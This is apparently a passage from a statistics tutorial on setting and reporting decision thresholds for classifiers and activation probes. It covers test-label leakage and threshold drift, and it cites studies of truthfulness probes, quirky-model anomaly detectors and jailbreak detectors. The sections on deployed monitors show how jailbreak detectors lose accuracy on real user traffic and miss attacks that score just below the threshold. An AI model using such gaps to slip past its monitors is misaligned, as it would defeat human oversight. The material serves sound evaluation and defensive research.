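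The researcher then runs the test once and reports the result, whatever it is. If they find a bug afterwards, they fix it and report both results. They also disclose any earlier look at the test data. Kim and colleagues report that they had inspected their test set while developing the analysis, and that they therefore froze all their methods and ran a further check by cross-validation on the training data.

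### When there is too little data for separate splits

With 200 labelled examples, setting aside 50 to choose the threshold weakens the probe, and 50 examples are too few to choose the threshold precisely. Out-of-fold scores avoid both problems. To get them, you divide the examples into five folds, keeping versions of the same item together, then train a probe on four folds and use it to score the fifth. You repeat this until you have scored every fold. Each example then has a score from a probe that wasn't trained on it, so you can use all 200 scores to choose the threshold. Finally, you train the probe you will use on all 200 examples.

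*The Knowing-Saying Gap* also set its thresholds on out-of-fold scores, but its folds did not keep versions of the same problem together. The grouped folds mentioned earlier were a separate check on the AUROC. The paper chose the layer with the highest average AUROC over five ordinary folds, trained a final probe on all the examples at that layer, and took three thresholds from the out-of-fold scores. The default threshold maximises Youden's J, and a conservative one is the 99th percentile of scores on examples without an error. On these data, these two thresholds were nearly the same because the classes hardly overlapped.

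The third threshold is 0.7 times the default, for a monitor that should intervene more often. It is always lower than the default because the probe's scores are probabilities, but the size of the drop on the logit scale depends on the default. Going from 0.5 to 0.35 is a drop of 0.6, while going from 0.95 to 0.665 is a drop of 2.3. If the scores were margins, multiplying a negative threshold by 0.7 would raise it. A target for TPR or FPR is a safer way to define a looser threshold.

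Out-of-fold thresholds come from the scores of five probes, each trained on 80% of the data, but are applied to a sixth, final probe whose scores may be shifted or spread differently. A simple check is to find the best threshold in each fold separately. If the five values are far apart compared with the spread of the scores, the pooled threshold may not suit the final probe.

Scikit-learn's tuning tool automates much of this. By default, it tunes the threshold with five-fold cross-validation and then retrains the classifier on all the data. Its folds keep the class proportions equal but aren't grouped by source item, so anyone with paired examples should supply their own folds. A "prefit" setting skips cross-validation for a classifier that is already trained, so the user has to supply fresh validation data.

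Out-of-fold scores can't give a clean estimate of how well a threshold works if the same labels were used to choose it. If there is no separate test split, nested cross-validation can estimate this instead. An outer loop holds out one fold as test data, and an inner loop chooses the layer and threshold using only the other folds. The chosen probe and threshold then classify the held-out fold, and the process repeats for each fold.

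scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* gives a small example, with 768 people, 268 of whom tested positive for diabetes. The outer loop was five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. Tuning for balanced accuracy raised it from 0.724 to 0.744, and lowered ordinary accuracy from 0.771 to 0.740. The threshold averaged 0.32, close to the base rate of 0.35, which is where it should be if the probabilities are well calibrated. On the outer training folds, the tuned balanced accuracy was 0.758, so measuring it there would have overstated the result by 1.4 points.

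Nested cross-validation evaluates a procedure rather than a single threshold, because each outer fold produces its own threshold. The threshold for actual use comes from running the inner procedure once on all the data. Five outer folds, five inner folds and 32 layers require 5 × (5 × 32 + 1) = 805 fits, by the formula in Baygin and colleagues' tutorial. This takes little compute for linear probes, because the activations only have to be computed once. Baygin and colleagues add that nesting gains little when the whole method is fixed in advance and a large test set is available.

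### How much data the midpoint needs

Setting a threshold for balanced accuracy takes few examples. Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1, the class means are 2 apart, and the validation slice has n examples of each class. Each estimated mean then has variance 1/n. If the threshold is the midpoint of the two estimated means, its variance is (1/n + 1/n)/4 = 1/(2n). With 50 examples per class, its standard error is 0.1.

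A threshold error that small hardly matters, because balanced accuracy is nearly flat around its maximum. Being off by e standard deviations lowers it by about 0.12 × e². At a standard error of 0.1, the average drop is 0.0012, or about 0.1 percentage points. Even with 10 examples per class, where the standard error is 0.22, the average drop is 0.6 points.

Searching through individual scores for the best balanced accuracy is less precise. With 50 examples per class, the threshold it finds has a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 in this model, according to large-sample theory, which lowers accuracy by about one point on average. The threshold's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. The search is the better choice when data is plentiful or the two classes' scores have very different spreads.

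Pairs of examples give a less precise threshold than the same number of unrelated examples if a statement's true and false versions tend to score high or low together. With a correlation of 0.5 and 50 pairs, the standard error of the midpoint is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for unrelated examples.

### How much data a cap on false positives needs

A cap on the false positive rate is much more demanding, because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of the validation negatives. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 examples from two normal distributions with means 0 and 2, the same model as in the earlier sections. The true false positive rate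 was within the cap for only about half of the thresholds, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

With about 500 negatives, the true false positive rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so most violations of the 5% limit are slight. With fewer negatives, the violations are larger. A team that has promised to stay under 5% still needs better than even odds of doing so.

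Tong and colleagues choose the threshold by rank instead. Take n independent negatives that played no part in training the probe, sort their scores from lowest to highest, set the threshold at the k-th score, and flag only scores strictly above it. Let q be the score that a fraction α of all negatives exceed, where α is the cap. The threshold breaks the cap only if it lies below q, and then at least k of the n sampled negatives lie below q. Each sampled negative does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the cap is at most the binomial sum

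v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j), for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule is to take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most an accepted risk δ, such as 5%.

The most cautious option is k = n, which puts the threshold at the highest negative score. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^n. If even that is larger than δ, no rank is safe. The smallest workable sample therefore satisfies

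n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The table gives this minimum for 95% confidence. The last two columns use the two-normal model with means 0 and 2 to show how much using the minimum sample lowers detection.

| Cap on FPR | Independent negatives needed | TPR if the exact threshold were known | Median TPR with the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 76% | 51% |
| 5% | 59 | 64% | 39% |
| 1% | 299 | 37% | 20% |

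Tong and colleagues' paper gives 45 for the 10% cap and 29 for a 5% cap at 90% confidence, but the formula gives 29 for the first and 45 for the second.

The minimum number of negatives is enough to set a threshold, but a good threshold takes more. With 1,000 negatives and a 5% cap, the rule leaves 38 above the threshold, instead of the 50 the obvious method allows, and typically gives a TPR of about 59%. More training data can't replace held-out negatives. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the size of the training set affects how many positives the classifier misses, but not whether the cap holds.

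The negatives must also be independent and resemble the ones the classifier will meet. Ten attempts at the same task count as one independent unit. If the cap applies to whole tasks, that unit's score is the highest of the ten. When there are too few units, the options are to raise the cap, accept lower confidence or set no threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set no threshold for a dataset with only 23 units.

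### Bootstrapping the threshold

The formulas for the midpoint assume a known spread and unrelated examples, but the bootstrap can estimate a threshold's uncertainty without those assumptions. You draw source items at random from the validation slice, with replacement, until you have as many as you started with. You then apply the complete threshold rule to this resample, including the rule for ties, and record the threshold. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded thresholds gives an approximate 95% interval.

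When you bootstrap the ten margins, the choice between thresholds of 3.1 and 3.75 depends on whether the negative at 3.6 or the positive at 3.2 appears more often in the resample. If you draw five positives and five negatives each time, 3.1 does better in 34% of resamples, 3.75 does better in 34%, and they tie in the other 32%. Both thresholds have 90% accuracy on the original ten examples, but ten examples are too few to choose between them.

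A searched threshold often jumps between distant gaps like this, so its bootstrap interval is only a rough guide. *cutpointr* also offers methods that make such jumps less likely by smoothing the curve of the criterion against the threshold before taking the maximum. The package uses the same resamples to estimate performance on new data. Each resample omits about 37% of the items, and the threshold chosen on the resample can be tested on those items.

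Moving the threshold within the interval changes decisions only for the scores inside it, so a wide interval containing few scores can matter less than a narrow one containing many.

### A complete run and what to report

Suppose you have 400 statements, each in a true and a false version, and want a linear probe that detects the true ones. The criterion is balanced accuracy. Because the validation slices will be small, you decide in advance to set the threshold at the midpoint between the two classes' mean scores.

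1. Split by statement: 200 pairs for training, 50 for choosing the layer, 50 for the threshold and 100 for the test.
2. Train a probe at each of 32 layers on the 200 training pairs.
3. Score the first 50 validation pairs. Layer 18 has the highest AUROC, 0.93, and true statements score higher than false ones, so the sign stays as it is.
4. Score the second 50 validation pairs with the layer-18 probe. The true statements average 5.10 and the false ones 3.06, so the threshold is (5.10 + 3.06)/2 = 4.08.
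5. Bootstrap the 50 pairs. With a standard deviation of 1 in each class, the interval for the threshold is roughly 3.9 to 4.3.
6. Record the threshold and everything else on the list above.
7. Score the 100 test pairs and apply both thresholds, 0 and 4.08.

If the true class means are 3 and 5, the ideal threshold is 4, so the estimate is 0.08 too high. That costs less than 0.1 percentage points of balanced accuracy. Even a threshold of 4.3 would have cost only about one point. The test results might be as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

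| Measure on 200 test statements | Threshold 0 | Threshold 4.08 |
|---|---|---|
| True statements called true (TPR) | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 (73% to 88%) |
| False statements called true (FPR) | 100 of 100 | 14 of 100 (9% to 22%) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 84% (78% to 88%) |
| AUROC | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.96) | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.96) |

A report of this run should include every number in the table. Accuracy at the threshold of 4.08 is the main result, and accuracy at 0 is what the default threshold would have given. The AUROC of 0.93 from step 3 is not a result, because it was the highest of 32.

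TPR and FPR are necessary because the 84% accuracy applies only to balanced data. With both rates, a reader can calculate the probe's performance at another base rate. If 10% of statements were true, the probe would label 82% of the true statements and 14% of the false ones as true, so only 39% of the statements it labeled true would be true.

The confidence intervals should reflect the number of independent items. Each statement contributes one example to the TPR and one to the FPR, so ordinary intervals for a proportion are fine for those two rates. The accuracy combines both versions of each statement, but its interval in the table is computed as if they were independent. Resampling whole pairs would be more exact.

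A false positive count of zero also needs a confidence interval. Zero false positives among 100 test negatives is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to 3%. With 20 negatives, the limit is 14%. Any report of a low false positive rate should therefore include the number of independent negatives tested.

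## How test labels leak into the choice

Test labels leak whenever they influence a choice that the test set is used to evaluate. This is seldom deliberate. A script may set the threshold at the best point on the test ROC curve by default, or a researcher may choose a layer by comparing test scores.

Choosing the threshold with the test labels can distort accuracy but not AUROC, while the other choices can distort both because they change the scores or their order.

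| What the test labels influenced | Accuracy, J and F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision threshold | Inflated | Unaffected |
| Sign of the scores | Inflated | Inflated |
| Layer or prompt | Inflated | Inflated |
| Training data, through items shared with the test set | Usually inflated | Usually inflated |

A paper that chose its threshold on the test set can therefore still have a sound AUROC.

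### Taking the threshold from the test ROC curve

The most direct leak is two lines of code that compute the ROC curve from the test scores and labels, then pick the threshold with the largest TPR − FPR. Accuracy at that threshold is an oracle result because the threshold was chosen using the test labels. A reviewer can find this leak by looking for any function that takes test labels as input and returns a threshold.

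"Accuracy at the optimal threshold" is a warning sign if the paper doesn't identify the data used to choose the threshold. Reporting the best F1 or J over all test thresholds is the same leak, even if the paper never mentions a threshold, because each maximum is the score at a threshold chosen using the test labels.

Oracle results are too high for two reasons. First, the threshold fits chance features of the test examples, an effect that shrinks as the test set grows. Second, the threshold hides any shift between validation and test scores, as in the earlier example where the negatives' mean moved from 0 to 3. More test data doesn't reduce this second effect.

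### What a useless score gains

The chance effect is easiest to calculate for a score that carries no information about the label. TPR and FPR at any threshold then estimate the same probability, so their true difference is zero. In a finite sample they differ by chance, and the search picks the threshold where the difference is largest.

That largest difference, J, is the largest gap in one direction between the empirical distributions of the two classes. Statisticians call it the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. With n test examples in each class and no real difference between the classes, its distribution for large n is

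P(J > x) ≈ e^(−nx²)

The average of a quantity that is never negative is the area under this curve, so

average J ≈ ½√(π/n)

If the threshold is chosen to maximize balanced accuracy on the test labels, even a useless score will usually appear to beat chance. With n = 50 test examples per class, the largest gap between the true and false positive rates averages about 0.125 for such a score, which gives a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.125)/2, or about 56%. About one useless score in twenty reaches 62%.

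If the researcher also chooses the sign on the test set, the search covers gaps in both directions. The distribution becomes

P(J > x) ≈ 2(e^(−nx²) − e^(−4nx²) + e^(−9nx²) − …)

Integrating term by term gives √(π/n) × (1 − ½ + ⅓ − …), and the series in brackets sums to ln 2. For n = 50, the average J is 0.174 and balanced accuracy is about 59%.

| Test examples per class | Best threshold | Best threshold and sign |
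|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| 200 | 53.1% | 54.3% |
| 1,000 | 51.4% | 51.9% |

These are large-sample approximations. An exact count for 50 examples per class, assuming no tied scores, gives 55.8% and 58.2%.

### What a good score gains

Medical researchers often choose a test's cutoff and estimate its accuracy on the same patients. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff values* (Leeflang, Moons and colleagues, 2008) simulated this practice with cutoffs that maximise J. When the true sensitivity (TPR) and specificity were both 84%, the estimates were about 90% in studies of 40 people and 86% in studies of 200. The shape of the score distributions made little difference.

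The two-normal model also has rates of 84% at its midpoint, so these figures apply to it fairly directly. A useless score would gain more, about 9 points with 40 examples and 4 points with 200, if the classes were equal in size. All thresholds are equally good for a useless score, so the search can find a lucky result anywhere on the scale. With a good score, only thresholds near the best one are accurate enough for luck to put them on top.

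In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the bias on real data. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression. A cutoff of 8 maximised J in this pool. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found the best cutoff in each sample, and compared its apparent accuracy with the accuracy of a cutoff of 8 in the whole pool. The last column below is the average of the two columns before it.

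| People per sample | Sensitivity overstated by | Specificity overstated by | Balanced accuracy overstated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 0.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.6 points | 0.6 points |

When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average error was below one point at every sample size. Most of the bias was in sensitivity, partly because a sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression. So the size of the smaller class is a better guide to the likely bias than the total number of examples.

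The best cutoff also ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 people, and only 17% of these samples gave the correct cutoff of 8. Levis and colleagues warn that researchers often take such differences as evidence that different groups of patients need different cutoffs. Likewise, when two small test sets for a probe appear to need different thresholds, the difference may be due to chance.

### The pneumonia benchmark

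Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) compared an oracle threshold with legitimate ones in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*. They trained nine image classifiers to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using a public dataset with a fixed test set. No patient appeared in both the training and validation data. They chose each threshold by maximising J on 770 validation images and tested on 618 images.

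| Threshold | Average balanced accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| Default, 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Best J on validation images | 0.787 |
| Matched to an assumed share of pneumonia cases | 0.863 |
| Best on the test labels (oracle) | 0.870 |

Choosing the threshold on validation data raised balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, and the oracle added another 0.083. Chance can explain only a small part of the second gain, because with this many test images the search would add only about 0.026 even for a useless score, and should add less for a good one.

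The rest of the gap comes from a real difference between the validation and test images. At the validation thresholds, the eight classifiers that started from pretrained networks had sensitivities of 96% or more but specificities of only 56% to 67%, so they misclassified too many healthy children as ill. Vangala and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the test images from the original training images. Its AUROC was 0.664 on images with pneumonia and 0.898 on normal ones, so the normal images differed more between the two sets. If they had reported only the oracle result of 0.870, readers would have seen no sign of this problem.

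The third threshold in the table corrects for the base rate. It ranks the test images by score and labels the top share positive, where that share is the assumed proportion of pneumonia cases. This recovered 92% of the gap between the validation threshold and the oracle without using any individual image's label. But the assumed proportion must come from outside the test set, because counting the test labels would make the threshold depend on them, though only through one number. Vangala and colleagues don't recommend the method as a general rule, because a reliable estimate of the proportion may not be available.

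### Choosing the sign, layer or prompt by test score

Choosing the sign on the test set means reporting the higher of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. The result can never be below 0.5, so chance can only move a useless score's result above 0.5. With 50 test examples per class, the AUROC of a useless score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058, and choosing the sign raises the average to 0.546.

Choosing a layer using test labels inflates the test AUROC more, because there are more candidates. The best of 32 independent useless scores would average an AUROC of about 0.62, or 0.64 if the researcher also picks each score's sign. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation from choosing among 32 layers is smaller. It is also smaller when one useful layer clearly beats the others, since luck then has less influence on the choice.

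Prompts can be worded in almost unlimited ways, and choosing one by its score on the test labels inflates that score. *Just Ask Jev* calls this bias selection inflation. For each benchmark, it had 15 to 40 ways of questioning the detector and combining the answers, so the best score would partly reflect the number of options tried. The paper therefore selected the best specially worded question on one half of the items and scored it on the other half, averaging over 20 splits. These questions beat a generic one by only 0.006 in AUROC, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.015. Without the split, careful wording could easily have appeared to matter.

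### Random directions as a control

A search over layers can produce a high AUROC without using the test labels. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a difference-of-means probe to detect violations of written rules such as data protection law. They used 40% of the data for training and 20% each for choosing the layer, choosing the threshold and testing. The probe averaged an AUROC of 0.952 on the test data.

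As a control, they replaced the probe's direction with random ones and ran the same search over 17 layers. The average AUROC on the test data was 0.71, instead of the 0.5 expected by chance. With the larger search they used for a probe based on the model's refusals, a random direction reached 0.77.

Sadhu and colleagues chose the layer on validation data, so this wasn't test leakage. A random direction is almost never exactly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, so in every layer it ranks examples slightly better or worse than chance. The search keeps the layer where it ranks them best. Because the direction really does separate the classes somewhat in that layer, much of its advantage over chance carries over to the test data. But that advantage isn't evidence that the probe learned anything from the training examples, so the right comparison for 0.952 is 0.71.

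This floor depends on the task. Sadhu and colleagues found floors between 0.50 and 0.65 when they applied the control to true and false statements and to the sentiment of film reviews. Without the search over layers, random directions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. More data didn't remove the floor. For sentiment, it was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of examples, whereas inflation from a lucky test set would have shrunk. Anyone using this control should therefore run random directions through their own search instead of borrowing a figure from another paper.

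Earlier researchers had noticed a similar effect when using labels to choose a probe's sign. Some methods find a direction in the activations without labels, then need a few labels to decide which end means "true". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, credit Roger with discovering that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC just from choosing the sign this way. They therefore included random probes as a baseline.

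Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. They drew ten million random probes, used easy questions with Alice to set each one's sign, and measured its AUROC on hard questions with Bob, so the test labels played no part in setting the sign. They concluded that directions that separate the classes reasonably well are fairly common. In another experiment, they trained probes on all the examples without labels, then set the sign using correct answers that a real user wouldn't have. They described this as an oracle.

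### Returning to validation after seeing the test result

A researcher can leak test labels into the choice of threshold without giving them to the code that sets it. Suppose a threshold at the midpoint of the validation scores gives 74% accuracy on the test set. The researcher then tries the threshold that maximizes Youden's J on the validation data and gets 79%. Both thresholds come from validation data alone, but the researcher chose which one to report by comparing their test accuracies, which depend on the test labels.

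The inflation grows with the number of rounds. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy on 100 test examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If a researcher tries ten equally good versions with independent errors and reports the best, the expected result is about 86%. In practice the versions share many errors, so the inflation is smaller. Changing only the threshold leaves AUROC the same, but changing the layer, prompt or training set can inflate AUROC too.

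Baygin and colleagues would reserve the word "test" for data that played no role in development. By that standard, the test set in this example became validation data as soon as the researcher changed something because of its result. Fixing a bug is different if the researcher would have fixed it whatever the score. But a disappointing result prompts a search for bugs and a good one usually doesn't, so the scores from before and after the fix both belong in the report.

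### Items that appear in several splits

Test labels can also leak through the data, when versions of the same item appear in both the training and test splits. A probe that has learned that a particular statement is false will score its paraphrases correctly without having learned anything about falsehood in general, and this raises both accuracy and AUROC.

Shared items can also make the test result worse when their versions have opposite labels. If the training split contains "Paris is in France" and the test split contains "Paris is in Spain", a probe that has linked "Paris" with "true" will score the test statement too high. Whether shared items raise or lower the result, they make it a poor guide to how the probe will perform on new items.

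Repeating the cross-validation doesn't help. Baygin and colleagues note that repeated splits can give very similar results even when every split has the same people's data on both sides. This agreement can look like evidence that the results are right.

A better check is to recompute the score on test items that share nothing with the training data. In Sadhu and colleagues' data, 68% of the test cases used a rule that also appeared in training. AUROC was 0.956 on all test cases and 0.962 on those with new rules, so the overlap did not inflate the average. In one of the 19 subject areas where they could make this comparison, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases with new rules remained, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

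### Unlabelled test data

Researchers disagree about methods that use the test examples but not their labels. A common one centres the activations on the mean of the test set. This can't change a linear probe's AUROC, but it can raise its accuracy from 50% to nearly that of the oracle threshold.

Baygin and colleagues take the strict view that every step that learns from data must exclude the observations used to estimate performance, and they count normalisation on the full dataset as leakage. The counterargument is that unlabelled examples are often available in practice. For example, someone screening an archive of a million transcripts has all of them before making any decision.

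Centring on the test set supports a claim about classifying a whole batch, but not about classifying a single new example as it arrives. The result also depends on what the batch contains. Setting the threshold at zero after centring in effect assumes that positives and negatives are equally common. If the researcher balanced the test set on purpose, that assumption holds only because the researcher knew the labels.

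The research group EleutherAI reports results with and without test-set statistics in an update on detecting anomalies in quirky models. The detectors were meant to flag when a model was answering in Bob's manner. "Online" detectors were trained only on trusted examples with names that, like Alice, call for correct answers. "Offline" detectors also used the whole test set without its labels. The best online method had an average AUROC of 0.87, and the best offline method had 0.94. On some datasets, AUROC was above 0.999 with test-set statistics and above 0.95 without them.

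AUROC could rise here because the offline methods did more than subtract a mean. The best one also used the covariance of the test activations, which changes how it ranks the examples. The best online method used a different scoring method, so the difference of 0.07 doesn't measure the value of the test data alone. EleutherAI adds that the offline task may be easier because Bob always uses the same faulty strategy, so the test set contains many examples of a single kind of anomaly. A detector that has to catch the first instance of a new kind would not have that advantage.

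Using unlabelled test data is legitimate if researchers disclose this and limit their claim to batches. If they also report the result without the test statistics, readers can see how much depends on them.

### What to do after a leak

A paper can report an oracle result if it labels it as one and puts it next to the accuracy at a threshold that no test label influenced, such as the default or the validation threshold. The difference shows how much accuracy a better threshold could add. The oracle result should not appear in the abstract or in a comparison with other methods.

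If the test labels were used only to choose the threshold, the AUROC is still valid, and the existing test set can give a fairer accuracy. An evaluator can split the test set in half by source item, choose a threshold on one half with a standard rule, and measure accuracy on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. This estimates how well a threshold works when it is chosen on labelled data of the same kind as the test set, but it doesn't show that the original validation threshold would have worked.

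Levis and colleagues also recommend publishing the accuracy at every threshold, not just the best one. Other researchers can then look up the result for a threshold they chose elsewhere.

If test scores influenced the choice of layer, sign or prompt, the researcher has to repeat that selection without the held-out part of the split. The repeated search has to include every original candidate, even those discarded early. A program can rerun its selection this way, but nobody can rerun a decision that a person made after reading test results, so in that case the researcher needs fresh test data.

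When fresh data are unavailable, statistical corrections can reduce the bias in a threshold result. Leeflang and colleagues tried assuming a particular distribution for the scores, smoothing the ROC curve, and leaving out one example at a time. These methods were less biased than the plain search but did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

Pooling all the data and drawing a new random split is risky because it can make the test easier. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier on properties of X-ray files, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, without showing it the images. In cross-validation within the original training data, its balanced accuracy was 0.992, because the files of healthy and ill children had been prepared differently. On the official test set, it was 0.496. Pooling the two sets and splitting them at random puts the same shortcut into both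 the training and test data.

Sadhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations that may break a given policy. A classifier that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.982 when they trained and tested it on different parts of the test set, but it did little better than chance on the test set when they trained it on the benchmark's own training split. So before re-splitting, it is worth checking whether a trivial classifier does much better on the new split than on the old one. If it does, collecting new test examples is a better way to fix the leak than re-splitting.

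## When a validation threshold fails on new data

Choosing a threshold before testing and keeping it fixed prevents leakage, but a threshold set on validation data is only suited to similar examples. On other data, the classifier may rank examples less well, which no change of threshold can correct. Or the scores may keep their order but shift up or down together, leaving the threshold too low or too high.

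Even a small shift in scores can push false positives above a cap. The table is calculated from the two-normal model, assuming that every score rises by the same amount after the threshold is set.

| Rise in all scores (standard deviations) | Balanced accuracy at the old midpoint | FPR at a threshold set for 5% | FPR at a threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 12.6% | 3.4% |
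| 1 | 73.9% | 26.0% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 57.9% | 63.9% | 37.2% |

If scores rise by half a standard deviation, balanced accuracy at the midpoint threshold falls by three points, but at a threshold set to cap the false positive rate at 5%, that rate becomes 2.5 times as high. Many more negatives score just below this second threshold than above it, so a small rise in scores moves many of them past it.

### A new subject area

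Sadhu and colleagues tested how well their compliance probe transfers between 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection, healthcare privacy and financial regulation. They fitted the probe's direction and threshold in one domain and applied both to another, for all 380 ordered pairs.

| Measure | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| Accuracy at the midpoint threshold | 0.903 | 0.880 on average, 0.556 at worst |
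| FPR at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% at the median, 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile |

Most thresholds worked tolerably on new data, but a few failed badly, which the averages hide. Some of the spread is due to chance, since no domain had more than 100 negatives for setting the threshold or 100 for testing it. But with 100 of each, chance alone would raise the 95th percentile of the false positive rate to only about 11%.

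The worst accuracy, 0.556, was at least partly due to the threshold. AUROC was at least 0.79 for every pair, so by the earlier inequality some threshold would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 0.676.

The scores still transferred poorly to other domains after they were converted to probabilities. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a logistic curve from scores to probabilities (Platt scaling) and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 0.023 in the same domain and 0.156 in other domains.

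### A new writing style

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* keeps the medical content fixed and changes the style. A language model rewrote 500 exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and colloquial text. Probes trained on the textbook versions were tested on 100 held-out questions in each style. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, with TPR and FPR calculated from the paper's accuracy and F1.

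| Style | AUROC | TPR at 0.5 | FPR at 0.5 | Accuracy at 0.5 | Best threshold on the test data | Accuracy at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 74.0% | 0.64 | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 64.5% | 0.97 | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 59.5% | 1.00 | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 63.0% | 0.04 | 68.0% |

The best thresholds range from 0.04 to 1.00, and the paper concludes that a threshold tuned on one style won't transfer to another. The range exaggerates the evidence for this conclusion. These are oracle thresholds, chosen to maximise Youden's J on the test labels, and the paper calls the resulting accuracy an optimistic ceiling. They raise accuracy by only 2.5 to 5.5 points, and with 100 examples in each class, a search on the test labels would gain about 4.4 points even for a useless score.

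At the fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe accepted 65% of the wrong answers in clinical notes but only 19% in colloquial text, which is better evidence that the scores moved. However, the paper picked the best layer separately for each style, so the two rates may come from different probes.

The same paper also reports a failure that no threshold could fix. When the textbook probes were applied to questions from a different medical exam, MedMCQA, their average AUROC fell by 0.21, to about 0.56. If the two classes' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold at that AUROC would give only 54% balanced accuracy.

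### From curated prompts to real users

Developers often set a monitor's threshold on a tidy public dataset and then use it on whatever people type. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what this does to detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied them to harmless prompts from two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and WildChat. These are the results for a linear probe on four models:

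| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts back to around 5%, but the probe then caught far fewer jailbreaks. So the high detection rates in the fourth column partly reflect a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

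A likely cause of the difference is that Dolly supplied 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues kept those prompts out of the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resembled them and scored lower than real users' prompts. Validation data from the same source as the training data can therefore give a threshold that is too low for data from other sources. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the difference. When Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the calibration for another detector, MTK, on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one, the false positive rate stayed below the rate from the Dolly threshold.

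MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, also shows how much a small change in the threshold can matter. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for one family of attacks but caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. The missed attacks had scores just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly caught all of them and raised the false positive rate to 7.6%.

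In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts by holding out whole datasets from a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, pooled AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. On the six datasets with their own test splits, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the dataset was held out.

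These figures don't show whether the ranking got worse or the threshold was misplaced. Different offsets between datasets can lower pooled AUROC on their own, as described earlier. Fomin had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, and 11 of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. AUROC is undefined within such a dataset. Accuracy at the default threshold equals the TPR if all the prompts are malicious and the specificity if all are harmless, so a shift in the scores alone can lower accuracy.

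### Alarm thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A guarantee on the false positive rate also depends on the new data resembling the validation data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* audits monitors in four settings and sets each threshold with an order-statistic rule like the one described earlier, which keeps the false positive rate under the cap with 95% confidence. The table gives the results for the activation probes.

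| What the probe predicts | Independent negatives for setting the threshold | Test FPR with a 5% cap | Test FPR with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 372 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
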